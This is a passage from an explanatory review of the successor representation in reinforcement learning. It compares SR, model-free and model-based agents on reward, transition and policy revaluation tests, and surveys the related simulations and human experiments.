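Even a perfect score on this measure would mean only that the agent predicts features accurately, and features can leave out real differences between states. Lehnert and Littman give an example with five states, A to E. State A always leads to C, while B leads to D or E with equal probability. After the first step, the average reward is 0.5 per step from either starting point, but an agent that starts from B gets either 1 at every step or nothing. One choice of features gives A and B the same description and still has no prediction error. An agent that uses those features will predict average rewards perfectly for any series of actions, but it can't tell that the reward from B depends on chance.

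Lehnert and Littman also simulated a lock with three dials of five positions each, giving 125 states. One dial was broken and spun at random, and the agent earned a reward when the other two both showed a four. They used successor features to learn which states the agent could treat as equivalent. The resulting grouping ignored the broken dial, which cut the 125 states to about 25. They then gave the grouping to an agent that had to learn a new lock with a different winning combination and one dial turning the opposite way. It learned almost as fast as an agent with a hand-written grouping. But on a lock where a different dial was broken, the agent with the learned grouping did worse than one that treated all 125 states as separate.

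The agent in these tests reused a reward-dependent decision about which differences between states to keep, rather than its old predictions about which state follows which. Lehnert and Littman have good reason to call learning such features akin to learning a model, because the features support predictions of average reward for any series of actions. But the features model only the parts of the environment that affect reward, whereas an exact SR for all 125 states would also have covered the broken dial.

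### Learned like a value

The same paper contains a proof that learning successor features can produce the same value estimates as model-free learning. Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of the features and that the agent already has the correct weights. One learner uses TD learning to learn successor features, and another uses it to learn values directly. If both have the same experience and learning rate, and matching starting points, their value estimates are identical after every step.

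We can check this on the path A1→B1→C1, with a known reward of 10 at C1. The agent that learns values directly has a value of 10 for C1 after the first pass, 9 for B1 after the second and 8.1 for A1 after the third. The agent that learns an SR and multiplies it by the reward weights gets the same values after the same passes. So while rewards stay the same, its state predictions give it no advantage, and an observer who saw only its values could not tell that it made predictions at all.

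The two results are compatible because the bound on one-step errors concerns what someone could compute from the predictions once the agent has them, while the proof about identical values concerns how the agent acquires them.

Researchers usually call a method model-based if it predicts states and model-free if it doesn't. In *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, Janner (2021) proposes asking instead when a method computes its long-range predictions. An agent with a one-step transition model computes them at decision time, so its errors build up as it strings predictions together. An agent with stored values computes them during training, where errors build up because it learns each prediction partly from other imperfect predictions.

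A successor representation (SR) predicts states, as a one-step model does, but it learns its long-range predictions during training, as a value function does. Janner calls the SR a "long-horizon, policy-dependent dynamics model".

However, Janner also writes that the difference between predicting states and predicting reward is "almost a detail", which is harder to accept. The model-free commuter and the one with an SR learned their long-run totals by the same method. They act differently after the bar closes only because the second commuter's totals are of visits to places rather than of reward.

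### A successor representation that can be sampled

Models are often used to generate possible futures, but successor features are poorly suited to this because they are averages. Suppose a robot will leave a room by the left door or the right door with equal probability, and the feature it predicts is its position. The average of the two positions is a point on the wall between the doors, where the robot will never be. A table with one column per state avoids this problem, because dividing each row of M by its total gives a set of probabilities over states. But such a table is impossible when the states are continuous, as positions are.

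Janner and colleagues built a predictor for continuous states, called the γ-model, that returns one possible future state each time the agent queries it. Imagine that the agent stops after each step with a probability of 1 − γ and otherwise carries on. The γ-model is trained to predict where the agent will be when it stops. Training works as follows:

1. Take a recorded step in which the agent was in state s, took action a and arrived in state s′.
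2. With probability 1 − γ, use s′ as the target, as if the agent had stopped there.
3. Otherwise, query the γ-model from s′ and use the state it returns as the target.
4. Adjust the γ-model so that it becomes more likely to return the target when queried from s with action a.

This is TD learning with a sampled state in place of a number. Janner and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained γ-model returns each state with probability equal to 1 − γ times the state's entry in the SR, if the SR starts counting at the next state. For the cat in the kitchen, if γ is 0.5, the model would return "kitchen" 75 per cent of the time and "garden" 25 per cent of the time. The agent can estimate a value by averaging the rewards of the states it samples and dividing by 1 − γ. If the garden gives a reward of 8 and the kitchen gives none, the average is 2 and the value is 4.

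An agent can also look further ahead in large jumps by querying the γ-model again from the state the model has just returned. Janner and colleagues calculate that a one-step model needs 299 steps to cover 95 per cent of the weight in a prediction with a discount factor of 0.99. By their formula, a γ-model trained with γ at 0.8 needs 59 steps, and one trained with γ at 0.99 needs only one. But training becomes harder as γ rises, because more of the targets come from the γ-model's own predictions.

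When γ is 0, every target is the observed next state, so the γ-model is an ordinary one-step transition model. The SR could arguably be called a model too, because the two differ only in the value of γ. But when γ is above 0, the predictions also depend on the policy. An agent with a one-step model can work out what would happen if it turned left and then, contrary to its usual policy, turned back. The γ-model accounts for the first action but assumes the usual policy after that.

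Janner and colleagues tested the γ-model on simulated control tasks. On two pendulum problems, its predictions from a single query resembled the results of 100 full simulations. When they added a γ-model to an established model-free method, the method learned a set of standard tasks about twice as fast and ended up performing as well as before. But the agent used a γ-model with γ set to 0.8 and relied on a stored value function for the more distant future, so the test doesn't show that state predictions alone would have been enough. Janner and colleagues also describe the tasks as having low to moderate dimensionality and leave learning from images for later work.

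### "Model", "cache" and "habit"

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* discusses the SR among methods that combine model-free and model-based features. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* applies labels from both kinds of method when it defines the SR as "a world model that enables planning via cached long-run predictions of future state". The labels are compatible because "cached" means that the agent worked out the predictions earlier and stored them, while "world model" refers to what the predictions are about. A stored value is also cached, but it is about reward.

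Philosophers have asked more generally what makes something in the mind a model rather than a mere representation. According to *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022), the leading answer is that a model is a structural representation, meaning one with a special format. A street map is a standard example, because its parts are arranged like the streets. The article instead argues, drawing on work in artificial intelligence, that a model is distinguished by what it represents.

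The SR does fairly well if the test is format, because the pattern of large and small entries in M mirrors which states lead to which. A list of values has no such pattern. If the test is content, the result depends on what a model has to represent. A single table M represents what will happen to an agent that keeps behaving as it does now. It doesn't represent how the environment would respond to each action, as the two cat flaps show, so it is more accurate to call it a model of the agent in its environment than a model of the environment. A complete, accurate set of tables for separate actions contains enough to count as either.

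"Habit" is the label that fits least well. Musial and colleagues describe a habit as inflexible, triggered by what comes before it and independent of any knowledge of what the action leads to. An SR agent's choices meet part of this description, because the present state determines which row of M the agent uses, and that row can be slow to change. But the row is knowledge of what the action leads to, even if it is out of date. Shimomura and colleagues say that behaviour based on the SR is "not fully goal-directed", and they repeat another group's phrase for it, a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The phrase makes sense if the prediction is habitual. On the Monday after the fence goes up, the commuter expects the left turn to take her to the bar because it always has, and given that expectation, turning left is a reasonable choice.

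## Which tests can tell state prediction from stored reward?

An SR agent and a model-free agent can have identical values while nothing changes, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something and watch what each does next. The usual design has three phases. In the learning phase, the agent travels from a start state until it knows which rewards lie ahead. In the relearning phase, the experimenter changes a reward or a transition and places the agent near the change so that it discovers it there. In the test phase, the agent returns to the start and chooses. For the commuter, the three phases were her many past evenings, the Saturday when a friend drove her to the locked bar, and Monday.

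### Keeping the agent away from the start

The agent must not travel from the start state during relearning, because a model-free agent could then learn from those trips to change its choice. The commuter's first choice, on Monday, is therefore the informative one. The model-free commuter walked to the locked door three times before going to the café on Thursday, and after that her choices no longer distinguished her from the model-based commuter.

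*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) built this rule into the layout of a task for artificial agents (LoCA stands for "local change adaptation"). The grid has an exit at each end, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. In the relearning phase, the first exit's reward drops to 1, and the agent always starts beyond a one-way passage close to that exit, so it can't reach the rest of the grid. Afterwards the agent may train everywhere, and at intervals the experimenters release it near the middle to see whether it heads for the exit with the reward of 2. The score adds up the training steps, weighted by the share of test runs that fail.

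A planner with a one-step transition model scored 0, even with a learning rate one tenth as large or when irrelevant details made the number of states five times larger. Two standard model-free methods scored about 15,000 and 40,000. So the test can be used to identify a planner that learns slowly, which a simple comparison of learning speeds could not do.

Experiments often break the rule by letting the agent learn from the usual start after the change. Russek and colleagues note that in several studies of whether animals find the best way round a blocked path, the animals discovered the block after setting out from the usual start. An agent with a plain SR could learn on that walk that the early part of the route no longer leads to the far end. *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* includes a task in which a reward and a punishment swap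 places and the simulated agent then collects the reward 20 times from the usual start. This task measures how quickly the agent relearns, not what it can work out before its first attempt.

The experimenter also needs to know that the agent learned the change during the relearning phase, because an agent that didn't will repeat its old choice whatever it stores. The experimenter can check this by offering the agent a choice between the later states before returning it to the start.

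### Changing a reward

Reward revaluation changes the reward at a later state without changing the transitions. The swap on the two separate paths, with 10 at the end of A1→B1→C1 and 1 at the end of A2→B2→C2, was one such test. The SR agent switched to A2, and the model-free agent stayed with A1. A model-based agent would also switch, by tracing each path step by step. A subject that starts from A2 after the swap isn't simply using its old stored values, but it could have either an SR or a one-step transition model.

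The classic experiments have the same limitation. In latent learning, an animal explores a maze without reward and later learns that it contains food. The psychologist Edward Tolman used such experiments to argue that rats have mental maps. In reward devaluation, the experimenter makes a food the animal has worked for less appealing, then checks whether the animal stops working for it. Both experiments change only what a place or an outcome is worth, so an agent with an SR can pass both tests.

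Blodgett's 1929 latent-learning experiment was also less strict than the three-phase design. *The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility*, by Ducarouge and Sigaud, describes how rats ran a maze of six T-junctions, with food at the end from the first day for some groups and only after two or six days for others. The late groups found the food by running the maze from its starting point, so the argument depends on how much faster they then improved than the rats that had always had food.

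Ducarouge and Sigaud fitted four kinds of simulated agent to Blodgett's averages. The SR agent scored −67 on a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A mixture of model-free and model-based choice scored −44, and a pure planner scored −27. The planner took the best route as soon as it had found the food, while the rats took longer to learn it. The shape of the learning curves is therefore some evidence for the SR, but passing a latent-learning test doesn't distinguish an SR agent from a planner, since both can pass.

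### Changing which state follows which

Transition revaluation keeps the rewards the same but changes which states lead to them. The reward of 10 is back at C1 and the reward of 1 is back at C2. During relearning, the agent starts at B1 and finds that it now leads to C2, then starts at B2 and finds that it now leads to C1. The correct values are 0.81 for A1 and 8.1 for A2, the same as after the reward swap.

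With a learning rate of 1, the SR agent now has these entries for the first path.

| From | A1 | B1 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The row for B1 is correct, and the agent computes B1's value as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The row for A1 is out of date because the agent updates a row only when it leaves that state, and it has not been back to A1. It therefore computes A1's value as 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, although the correct value is 0.81, and starts from A1 again. The values for A1 and B1 can't both be correct, since A1 leads only to B1, but the agent's calculation doesn't compare them.

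A model-based agent looks up A1→B1 and then B1→C2, calculates a value of 0.81 for A1, and so starts from A2. A model-free agent makes the same mistake as the SR agent because it relies on the same stored value of 8.1. Failing this test is therefore evidence for an SR only if the same subject can also pass reward revaluation.

### Changing the best choice on the way

Even that combination may simply reflect new routes being harder to learn than new rewards, since a planner with this weakness would also do better at reward revaluation. Policy revaluation avoids this problem by changing only a reward, but in a way that still makes the SR fail.

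Suppose an agent at W can go to U, which gives a reward of 10, or to X. From X it can go to Y, which also gives a reward of 10, or to Z, which gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going to U is worth 9 and going to X is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent learns to choose U from W, and to choose Y whenever it starts at X. Then the experimenter places it at Z, where it now finds a reward of 100.

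The best plan from W is to go to X and then Z, which is worth 0.81 × 100 = 81, and a planner will find it. The SR agent learned its predictions while it was choosing Y, so its discounted occupancies for the move to X are 0.81 for Y and 0 for Z. It therefore multiplies the new reward of 100 by 0, values the move to X at 8.1, and goes to U for 9. Its reward weights are correct and no transition has changed, so the error comes only from its outdated prediction of what it would do at X.

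A random-policy SR has 0.405 for each branch, which gives the move to X a value of 0.405 × 10 + 0.405 × 100 = 44.55. That is far too low, but it is more than the 9 for going to U, so the agent makes the right choice. If the reward at Z were only 12, the agent would wrongly go to U, for the same reason it undervalued the fork at B1.

The table shows the values each agent would compute from the start, assuming it learns nothing more between the relearning phase and the test.

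| Agent | Reward revaluation (C1 and C2 swap rewards) | Transition revaluation (B1 and B2 swap successors) | Policy revaluation (Z comes to pay 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A1 8.1, A2 0.81: fails | A1 8.1, A2 0.81: fails | X 8.1, U 9: fails |
| SR | A1 0.81, A2 8.1: passes | A1 8.1, A2 0.81: fails | X 8.1, U 9: fails |
| Random-policy SR | A1 0.81, A2 8.1: passes | A1 8.1, A2 0.81: fails | X 44.55, U 9: passes |
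| Model-based | A1 0.81, A2 8.1: passes | A1 0.81, A2 8.1: passes | X 81, U 9: passes |

No single test separates all four agents, but each agent passes a different set of tests. The random-policy SR fails transition revaluation because the two paths offer no choices, so its table for those paths is the same as the ordinary SR's.

The size of the new reward affects how well the test separates an SR agent from a planner. Suppose the SR agent still went to Z on one visit to X in twenty. With 100 at Z, it would value the move to X at 0.81 × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100), or about 11.7, and would pass. With 20 at Z, it would get about 8.5 and fail, while a planner would get 16.2 and pass. A moderate reward therefore makes a better test than a very large one, unless the agent has completely stopped going to Z.

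### Three kinds of SR agent in a maze

Russek and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with 500 runs of each agent on each task. They built three versions of the SR to find out how much of the flexibility that people usually credit to planning could come from an SR.

The plain version learns its table by TD learning. In the latent-learning task, it wandered the maze for 25,000 steps. The experimenters then placed it on a newly rewarded square 20 times, without letting it walk there. The values it computed immediately afterwards gave the shortest path from the start to the reward. A comparison agent with stored values could look one step ahead before each move, but it had learned nothing about how to get to the reward.

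In the detour task, the plain SR agent explored for 10,000 steps and made five trips from the start to a reward. The experimenters then blocked its route with a wall and placed the agent beside the wall 40 times. The agent learned that the square next to the wall no longer led onwards, but its predictions for the earlier squares stayed the same, so from the start it would have walked straight towards the wall.

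The second version stores one-step transitions and a record of how often it has taken each action, rather than the SR itself. It combines these into P and computes M from P before every decision. When the wall goes up, the agent changes the probabilities for one square, and recomputing M updates every row that depends on them. This agent passed both the latent learning and detour tasks.

But it failed policy revaluation. The agent made 20 trips to a reward of 10, alternating between two starting squares, and then learned of a reward of 20 on a square that its usual routes avoided. Because P includes the agent's old habits, the recomputed M still predicted no visits to that square from one of the starting squares, and the agent would have set off for the smaller reward. None of the four agents in the table would pass reward and transition revaluation but fail policy revaluation.

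The agent has a one-step transition model but can't use it to search for the best route, because of an assumption about brain anatomy. Russek and colleagues suppose that the brain predicts states in the cortex or hippocampus and attaches rewards to them at a later stage, in a deeper region called the striatum. The state predictions then can't take account of which action is best, because that depends on the rewards. If the brain isn't organised this way, there is less reason to expect anyone to fail as this agent does.

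The third version, SR-Dyna, stores individual steps as well as its table, and replays those steps between decisions. Each replayed step updates the table as if the agent had just taken it. The table has a row for each action in each state, and the update assumes that the agent will next take whichever action now looks best, not the one it originally took. After each change to the maze, Russek and colleagues allowed the agent either 10,000 replayed steps or 10. With 10,000 it passed the latent learning, detour and policy revaluation tests, but with 10 it passed only latent learning, like the plain SR.

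Russek and colleagues also tested Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to update stored values directly. It passed all three tasks with 10,000 replayed steps and none with 10. They tried a wide range of parameter settings and found some that made successful agents fail, but none that made a failing agent pass.

### How one replayed step repairs the table

The two-path example shows why replay has such a large effect. After transition revaluation, the SR agent has a correct row for B1 and an old one for A1. Suppose that, before the test, it remembers the step A1→B1 and applies the usual rule with a learning rate of 1. The new row for A1 is one visit to A1 plus 0.9 times the row for B1:

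- 1 for A1
- 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for B1
- 0.9 × 0 = 0 for C1
- 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for C2.

The value of A1 is now 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which is correct. Replaying A2→B2 raises the value of A2 to 8.1 in the same way, and the agent passes the test without returning to either start. With a learning rate of 0.3, as in the simulations by Russek and colleagues, replaying each step twice would be enough to reverse the preference if the rows for B1 and B2 were already correct.

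A longer path needs more replay, and the order matters. If a state S led to A1, replaying S→A1 before A1→B1 would only copy the old prediction one step further back. An agent that picks memories at random has to replay many steps before it happens to replay them in a useful order, which helps to explain the difference between 10 and 10,000. Replaying an old memory, such as B1→C1 from the learning phase, also undoes part of what the agent has just learned. SR-Dyna reduces this problem by favouring recent memories.

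One replayed step can also correct the value in the policy example. When the agent replays W→X, the best action from X is now to go to Z, so the update gives Z a discounted occupancy of 0.81 and the move to X a value of 81. If the update assumed the agent's old choice of Y, the value would stay at 8.1 however often the agent replayed the step.

A model-free agent can do this without an SR. Once it has relearned a value of 0.9 for B1, it can replay A1→B1 and change the value of A1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After a reward swap, the same agent would need to replay B1→C1 and then A1→B1, whereas an SR agent would need no replay. So reward revaluation can distinguish the two only if the agent has had little opportunity for replay.

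### What a pass or a failure can establish

Passing a reward revaluation test shows that the subject did more than read off its old values, but it doesn't show that the subject predicts states unless the experimenter has reason to rule out replay. Passing a transition revaluation test rules out a plain SR whose distant rows have not changed since the learning phase. It leaves open whether the subject planned at the start state or updated its table beforehand. An agent that replays its experience has a record of individual steps, as a planner does, so the two differ mostly in when they do the computation.

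Experiments can test when an agent needs time to compute. A planner needs it at the moment of choice, while SR-Dyna needs it earlier. Russek and colleagues predict that if the rest before the test is shortened or filled with a distracting task, an agent like SR-Dyna will still handle reward revaluation but not the other two. Dyna-Q should lose all three abilities. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used reward revaluation with 24 people to study replay during rest. A benefit of replay in that test alone would fit Dyna-Q better than SR-Dyna, since an SR can handle a change in reward without replay. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* raises the possibility that some replay in the brain keeps an SR accurate as memories fade and the environment changes.

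Even without replay, an SR agent can partly pass transition revaluation. Geerts and colleagues simulated one that tracks how uncertain each entry in its table is and which entries tend to change together. During learning, the predictions from the first and second states of a path had changed together, so when the agent later found that the second state led somewhere new, it also adjusted the first state's row without revisiting that state. This method requires a second, much larger table with an entry for every pair of entries in the SR, which means 1,296 numbers for six states and a trillion for a thousand states.

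Short tasks are even easier to pass. An agent that stores values and looks one step ahead passes transition revaluation on the two paths with no SR, no replay and hardly any planning. At A1, it predicts that B1 comes next, looks up the value of 0.9 that it relearned there, and computes 0.81. To detect this strategy, the experimenter needs a longer path and a relearning phase that begins at least two steps beyond the start.

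Partial success is especially hard to interpret. A subject that does well after a change in reward but less well after a change in transitions might combine an SR with planning or with a limited amount of replay. In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) instead propose a network that stores each event with its context (a running blend of what came before) and makes predictions by recalling events that resemble the present one. They report that it reproduces the human pattern of results in these tests without an SR or a separate planner.

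Failures are ambiguous too, because an agent can have a model and still not use it well. In the LoCA test, where lower scores are better, van Seijen and colleagues included an agent with a one-step transition model that updated only the current state's value at each step. It scored about 1,700, against 0 for the full planner. When irrelevant details made the number of states ten times larger, it scored about 15,700, slightly worse than the better of the two model-free methods did without those details.

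*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) examined such failures by comparing three tabular agents that learned the original task about equally well. Only one adapted when the reward at the first exit fell. It had a one-step transition model and, at each step, updated the value of a state picked at random from the whole grid. A second agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state, so during relearning it never corrected the values of distant states.

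The third agent's model predicted two steps ahead and assumed that the agent would behave as it had during training. The SR makes the same assumption over a much longer horizon, which is why it struggles with policy revaluation. A plain SR would probably fail the LoCA test for the same reason, even though only a reward changes. An agent that has learned to head for the first exit from most of the grid predicts almost no visits to the other exit, so it would have little reason to turn round.

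The two failing agents collected less reward than a model-free one. The model-free agent kept going to the first exit, where it now got 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and got nothing. Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known methods that learn predictive models from images, on a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, and both adapted poorly. These agents were built to predict future states, so failing such a test does not show that an agent only stores reward.

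The original LoCA test changes only rewards, so it can't compare reward revaluation with transition revaluation. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes a version in which transitions change as well. Rewards in that task also vary at random, so researchers would need a matching test with fixed transitions before attributing an agent's failure to outdated state predictions.

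## What did people do in these tests?

Researchers had usually taken success in reward revaluation as evidence of planning, but an SR would also produce it. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Momennejad, Russek and colleagues therefore tested the same people on both reward revaluation and transition revaluation. People who rely at least partly on an SR should score higher on reward revaluation, while those who plan, use stored values or mix the two should score equally on both tests.

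### Two paths of three pictures

In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. Each game had six pictures of faces, scenes or objects, arranged in two paths of three, and each path ended in a reward. The players made no choices along the way. They watched the pictures one at a time and, to show that they were paying attention, reported whether each was a face, a scene or an object. After every five pictures they indicated which of the two middle pictures they preferred. The learning phase ended once they had picked the one on the better path three times, or after 20 pictures.

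During relearning, players started from the middle pictures. In eight games the two final rewards had changed places, in another eight each middle picture now led to the other path's ending, and in four control games nothing had changed. Players then rated on a sliding scale which starting picture led to more reward.

People's preferences shifted more after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they also shifted much more after transition changes than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05), where they hardly shifted. Giallanza and colleagues, who later modelled this experiment, report average scores of 0.52 after reward changes and 0.45 after transition changes, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). They give a t of 10.148 for the difference between these two scores, but that figure is for the comparison between reward changes and the control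 games.

A pure SR can't explain these results, because it predicts no adjustment to a transition change. Momennejad and colleagues modelled each rating as a weighted average of an SR's rating and a planner's. Both parts respond fully to a change in reward, but only the planner responds to a change in transitions. The planner's share is roughly the score for transition changes divided by the score for reward changes, 0.45/0.52, or 87 per cent. On this reading, the SR accounted for about an eighth of the average judgement.

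The mixture fitted well, but it could have matched almost any results in which people did better after reward changes than after transition changes. It has two adjustable numbers, and Momennejad and colleagues fitted it to the group averages for three conditions, one of which was close to zero under every model. The evidence for an SR is therefore the gap between the scores, and the fit of the mixture adds little.

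The 87 per cent may not all reflect planning either. Momennejad and colleagues call their mixture a rough proxy and say replay could produce the same behaviour. Relearning began only one step from the start, so players could also have adjusted by looking one step ahead and using the middle picture's new value.

### Are new routes just harder to learn?

Another possible explanation for the gap between the scores is that people plan but take longer to learn that a route has changed than that a reward has.

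Suppose a planner learns two paths, A1→B1→C1 and A2→B2→C2, with a reward of 10 at C1 and 1 at C2. It updates its reward estimates with a learning rate of 0.9 and its transition model with a learning rate of 0.1. If the rewards swap, one visit to each end changes the estimates to 1.9 for C1 and 9.1 for C2, and the planner switches to A2. If the transitions swap, then after one visit to B1 the model still gives a 90 per cent probability that B1 leads to C1. The planner needs seven visits to each middle state before its model rates the new routes as more likely than the old ones. If relearning stops after three visits, the planner passes reward revaluation and fails transition revaluation, as an SR agent would.

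The first experiment already provided some evidence against this explanation, because players reached the learning criterion no sooner after reward changes than after transition changes. But policy revaluation is a more direct test. Only a reward changes, so the slow planner should pass and an SR agent should fail.

Momennejad and colleagues added policy revaluation in a second experiment, in which people moved through the rooms of a castle. From the first room they chose one of two middle rooms, and from there one of the final rooms, which held the rewards. The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices, which left 88. Each person played four games, one for each kind of change and one as a control.

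During learning, the richest final room could be reached from only one of the two middle rooms. The best plan later switched to the other middle room, for a different reason in each game:

- In reward revaluation, the final room that people already preferred from that middle room became the richest.
- In transition revaluation, the available doors changed, so that only that middle room led to the richest final room.
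- In policy revaluation, the final room with the smallest reward became the richest, so people would have to change their choice in the middle room as well.

Each person completed nine relearning trials, none of which began in the first room, and then made a single choice from that room. The odds of switching to the newly better side were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. People switched about as often after policy changes as after transition changes (Z = 0.56), and far more often after all three kinds of change than in the control condition.

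A mixture of SR and planning predicts this result. The result also counts against the slow planner, which should have handled the policy change as easily as the reward change. But the argument depends on one comparison, between reward and policy revaluation, with one choice per person in each condition. The difference was statistically reliable (Z = 2.61), but a failure to replicate it would not be very surprising.

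### A larger task with a different result

Musial and colleagues later ran a longer version of the castle task online with 520 people. Half were high-risk drinkers and half were low-risk, according to a standard questionnaire. Half of each group searched the rooms of a virtual apartment for cash, and the other half collected glasses of their favourite alcoholic drink in a virtual bar. The researchers expected high-risk drinkers to rely more on an SR, especially in the bar.

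Each environment had ten rooms in five stages. People chose between two doors in the first room and again in the second, which gave four possible paths. Each later room had only one exit. In the learning phase, everyone first took each path once, with the other doors closed, and then made 20 runs choosing freely. The nine relearning trials began in the third-stage rooms. In the test phase, people chose a path from the start five times, without seeing where it led or what they earned.

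Musial and colleagues used five conditions: reward revaluation, transition revaluation, policy revaluation, goal-state revaluation and a control. In goal-state revaluation, a new reward appeared in a previously empty room on the way to a small reward. This condition was meant to detect a reduced SR, which would have no column for the empty room.

The table gives odds ratios for switching in this task and the castle task. An odds ratio of 25 would raise a 10 per cent chance of switching to 74 per cent.

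| Comparison | Castle task (88 people) | Ten-room task, everyone (520) | Ten-room task, low-risk drinkers in the apartment (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward against transition | 2.2 | 25.0 | 1,192 |
| Policy against transition | 1.1 (not reliable) | 19.6 | 765 |
| Policy against reward | 0.5 | 0.8 (not reliable) | 0.6 (not reliable) |
| Transition against control | 10.1 | 16.3 | 1.3 (not reliable) |

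The odds ratios in the two studies are not strictly comparable. The 2026 analysis estimates odds for an individual participant, which tends to give larger ratios than the population averages estimated in 2017. Ratios also become very large when hardly anyone switches in one of the conditions. It is safer to compare which differences were reliable.

Reward changes again produced more switching than transition changes, and the difference now looked much larger. After a transition change, low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched about as rarely as they did by mistake in the control condition. Musial and colleagues think that planning may have been too demanding in a ten-room environment, and that people had no chance to discover that their SR values were wrong. The greater distance may also have mattered. Relearning now began two steps from the start, so looking one step ahead and using a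 stored value would no longer have corrected the first choice.

The results for policy revaluation, however, were the opposite of those from 2017, with people adapting to a policy change about as well as to a reward change. An SR learned from a person's own choices should have failed here, because people had almost never visited the newly rewarded room while choosing freely. Musial and colleagues checked whether some people had explored enough to include that room in their predictions. Participants had taken the least rewarding path on only about 1 per cent of learning trials. At that rate, even the largest reward, €45, would add less than 50 cents to a predicted value. Those who took the path more often were also no better at policy revaluation relative to transition revaluation.

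Musial and colleagues simulated the standard SR on this task with 25 combinations of learning rate and discount factor (γ). It produced the expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily, and when γ was high, it failed every kind of revaluation. In one setting that produced the pattern, γ was 0.5, so a reward of €45 three steps ahead counted for about €5.60. People told to collect as much cash as possible have no obvious reason to discount so steeply. The simulated agents also often failed to learn the best path in the first place, whereas at most 6 per cent of people failed in any condition.

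The new goal-state condition was a weaker test of the reduced SR than intended. People did about as well in it as in reward revaluation, but simulated agents with a reduced SR sometimes did well too, so the result doesn't rule out a reduced SR. These agents can succeed because of how they learn their reward weights. When a reward appears in an empty room, the agent gets more reward than it expected and raises the weights of all the rewarded rooms that it predicts will come next. This credits the new reward to an old goal further along the path, so the agent values the path more even though the room itself has no column in the reduced SR.

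### The two accounts that remain

These results left Musial and colleagues with two main candidates, one of which was the slow planner that the castle experiment had seemed to rule out. In their simulations, a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions behaved like people: it did well after reward, goal-state and policy changes and worse after transition changes.

The other was a random-policy SR, which can adjust to a new reward in a room the person has learned to avoid, but not to new connections between later rooms.

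The task's layout could have encouraged people to form a table like this. An agent that chooses at random, with equal odds, at both choice points takes each of the four paths equally often, and in the forced trials everyone took each path exactly once. The castle task had no forced trials, which may be why people did worse there on policy revaluation. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same task with and without forced trials.

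To turn this idea into a working model, Musial and colleagues had to assume that people formed the table during the forced trials and then left it unchanged through the 20 free runs. In the best-fitting version, they also assumed that people reduced the table to four rooms before relearning began. None of this was in their preregistration, the plan they published before collecting data. They added both surviving accounts after seeing that none of their original models could explain the results, and they do not claim that people used exactly these strategies.

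They compared the accounts with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of fit that penalises each adjustable number in a model and for which lower scores are better. Both accounts fitted better when mixed with some model-free learning, which helps to explain why people sometimes stuck to their old path after a change. Across all 520 people, the average score was 125.79 for the mixed version of the reduced random-policy SR and 130.94 for the mixed version of the slow planner.

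The SR model's advantage of 5.15 points is about the size of BIC's penalty for one extra adjustable number. The slow planner has one more than the SR model because it uses separate learning rates for rewards and transitions. The penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of observations. Each person made 250 free choices in the learning and test phases, so the penalty would be about 5.5 points if each choice counted as an observation, and 4.8 if each run through the rooms did. The two models must therefore have predicted people's choices almost equally well.

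Musial and colleagues offer other evidence for the SR. When they simulated choices from the fitted models, the SR models came closer to reproducing the size of the gap between transition revaluation and the other conditions. The researchers also had trouble recovering the slow planner's learning rates from simulated data, so the fits are weak evidence of how slow such a planner would have to be. But across all 520 people, transition changes produced more switching than the control. A slow planner that has partly learned the new routes could explain that, while a random-policy SR that never revises its distant predictions doesn't.

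They conclude that a random-policy SR mixed with model-free learning is the most likely explanation they considered, but that they can't rule out the slow planner with these data. A longer relearning phase could help to decide between the two. After enough visits to the changed rooms (seven in the example), a slow planner would start to pass transition revaluation, while an SR agent would keep failing until it travelled from the start again. Making some transitions and rewards random would also help to distinguish the models.

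A random-policy SR predicts long-run visits and a slow planner predicts one step at a time, so both accounts involve predicting states. Deciding between them matters less for whether people predict states than for which algorithm they use. Stored values alone can't explain why people switched to a path whose reward had changed while they were elsewhere. But the evidence for an SR in particular is weaker than the large gap between reward and transition revaluation might suggest.

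### Faster or slower after a change of route

Planning takes time, so slower responses may be a sign of it. In the picture experiment, people took longer to respond after transition changes than after reward changes (t(57) = 2.08). Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people with an SR use slower planning when they need it most, when their stored predictions are wrong.

In the ten-room task, people took 552 milliseconds on average after transition changes, compared with 599 after reward changes and 616 after policy changes. Musial and colleagues also interpret this as evidence for an SR. They argue that a slow planner would still have to work through the rooms before choosing, so it shouldn't be faster after transition changes. An SR agent has an easier decision in this condition because its predictions from the starting state and its reward weights haven't changed, so the option it preferred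 before still stands out clearly from the others.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. People in the picture experiment often adjusted to transition changes, so they may have spent extra time working out the answer. In the ten-room task they mostly didn't adjust, so they may have had little extra work to do. Still, if an SR can explain both slower and faster responses, response times are not strong evidence for it unless researchers predict the direction in advance.

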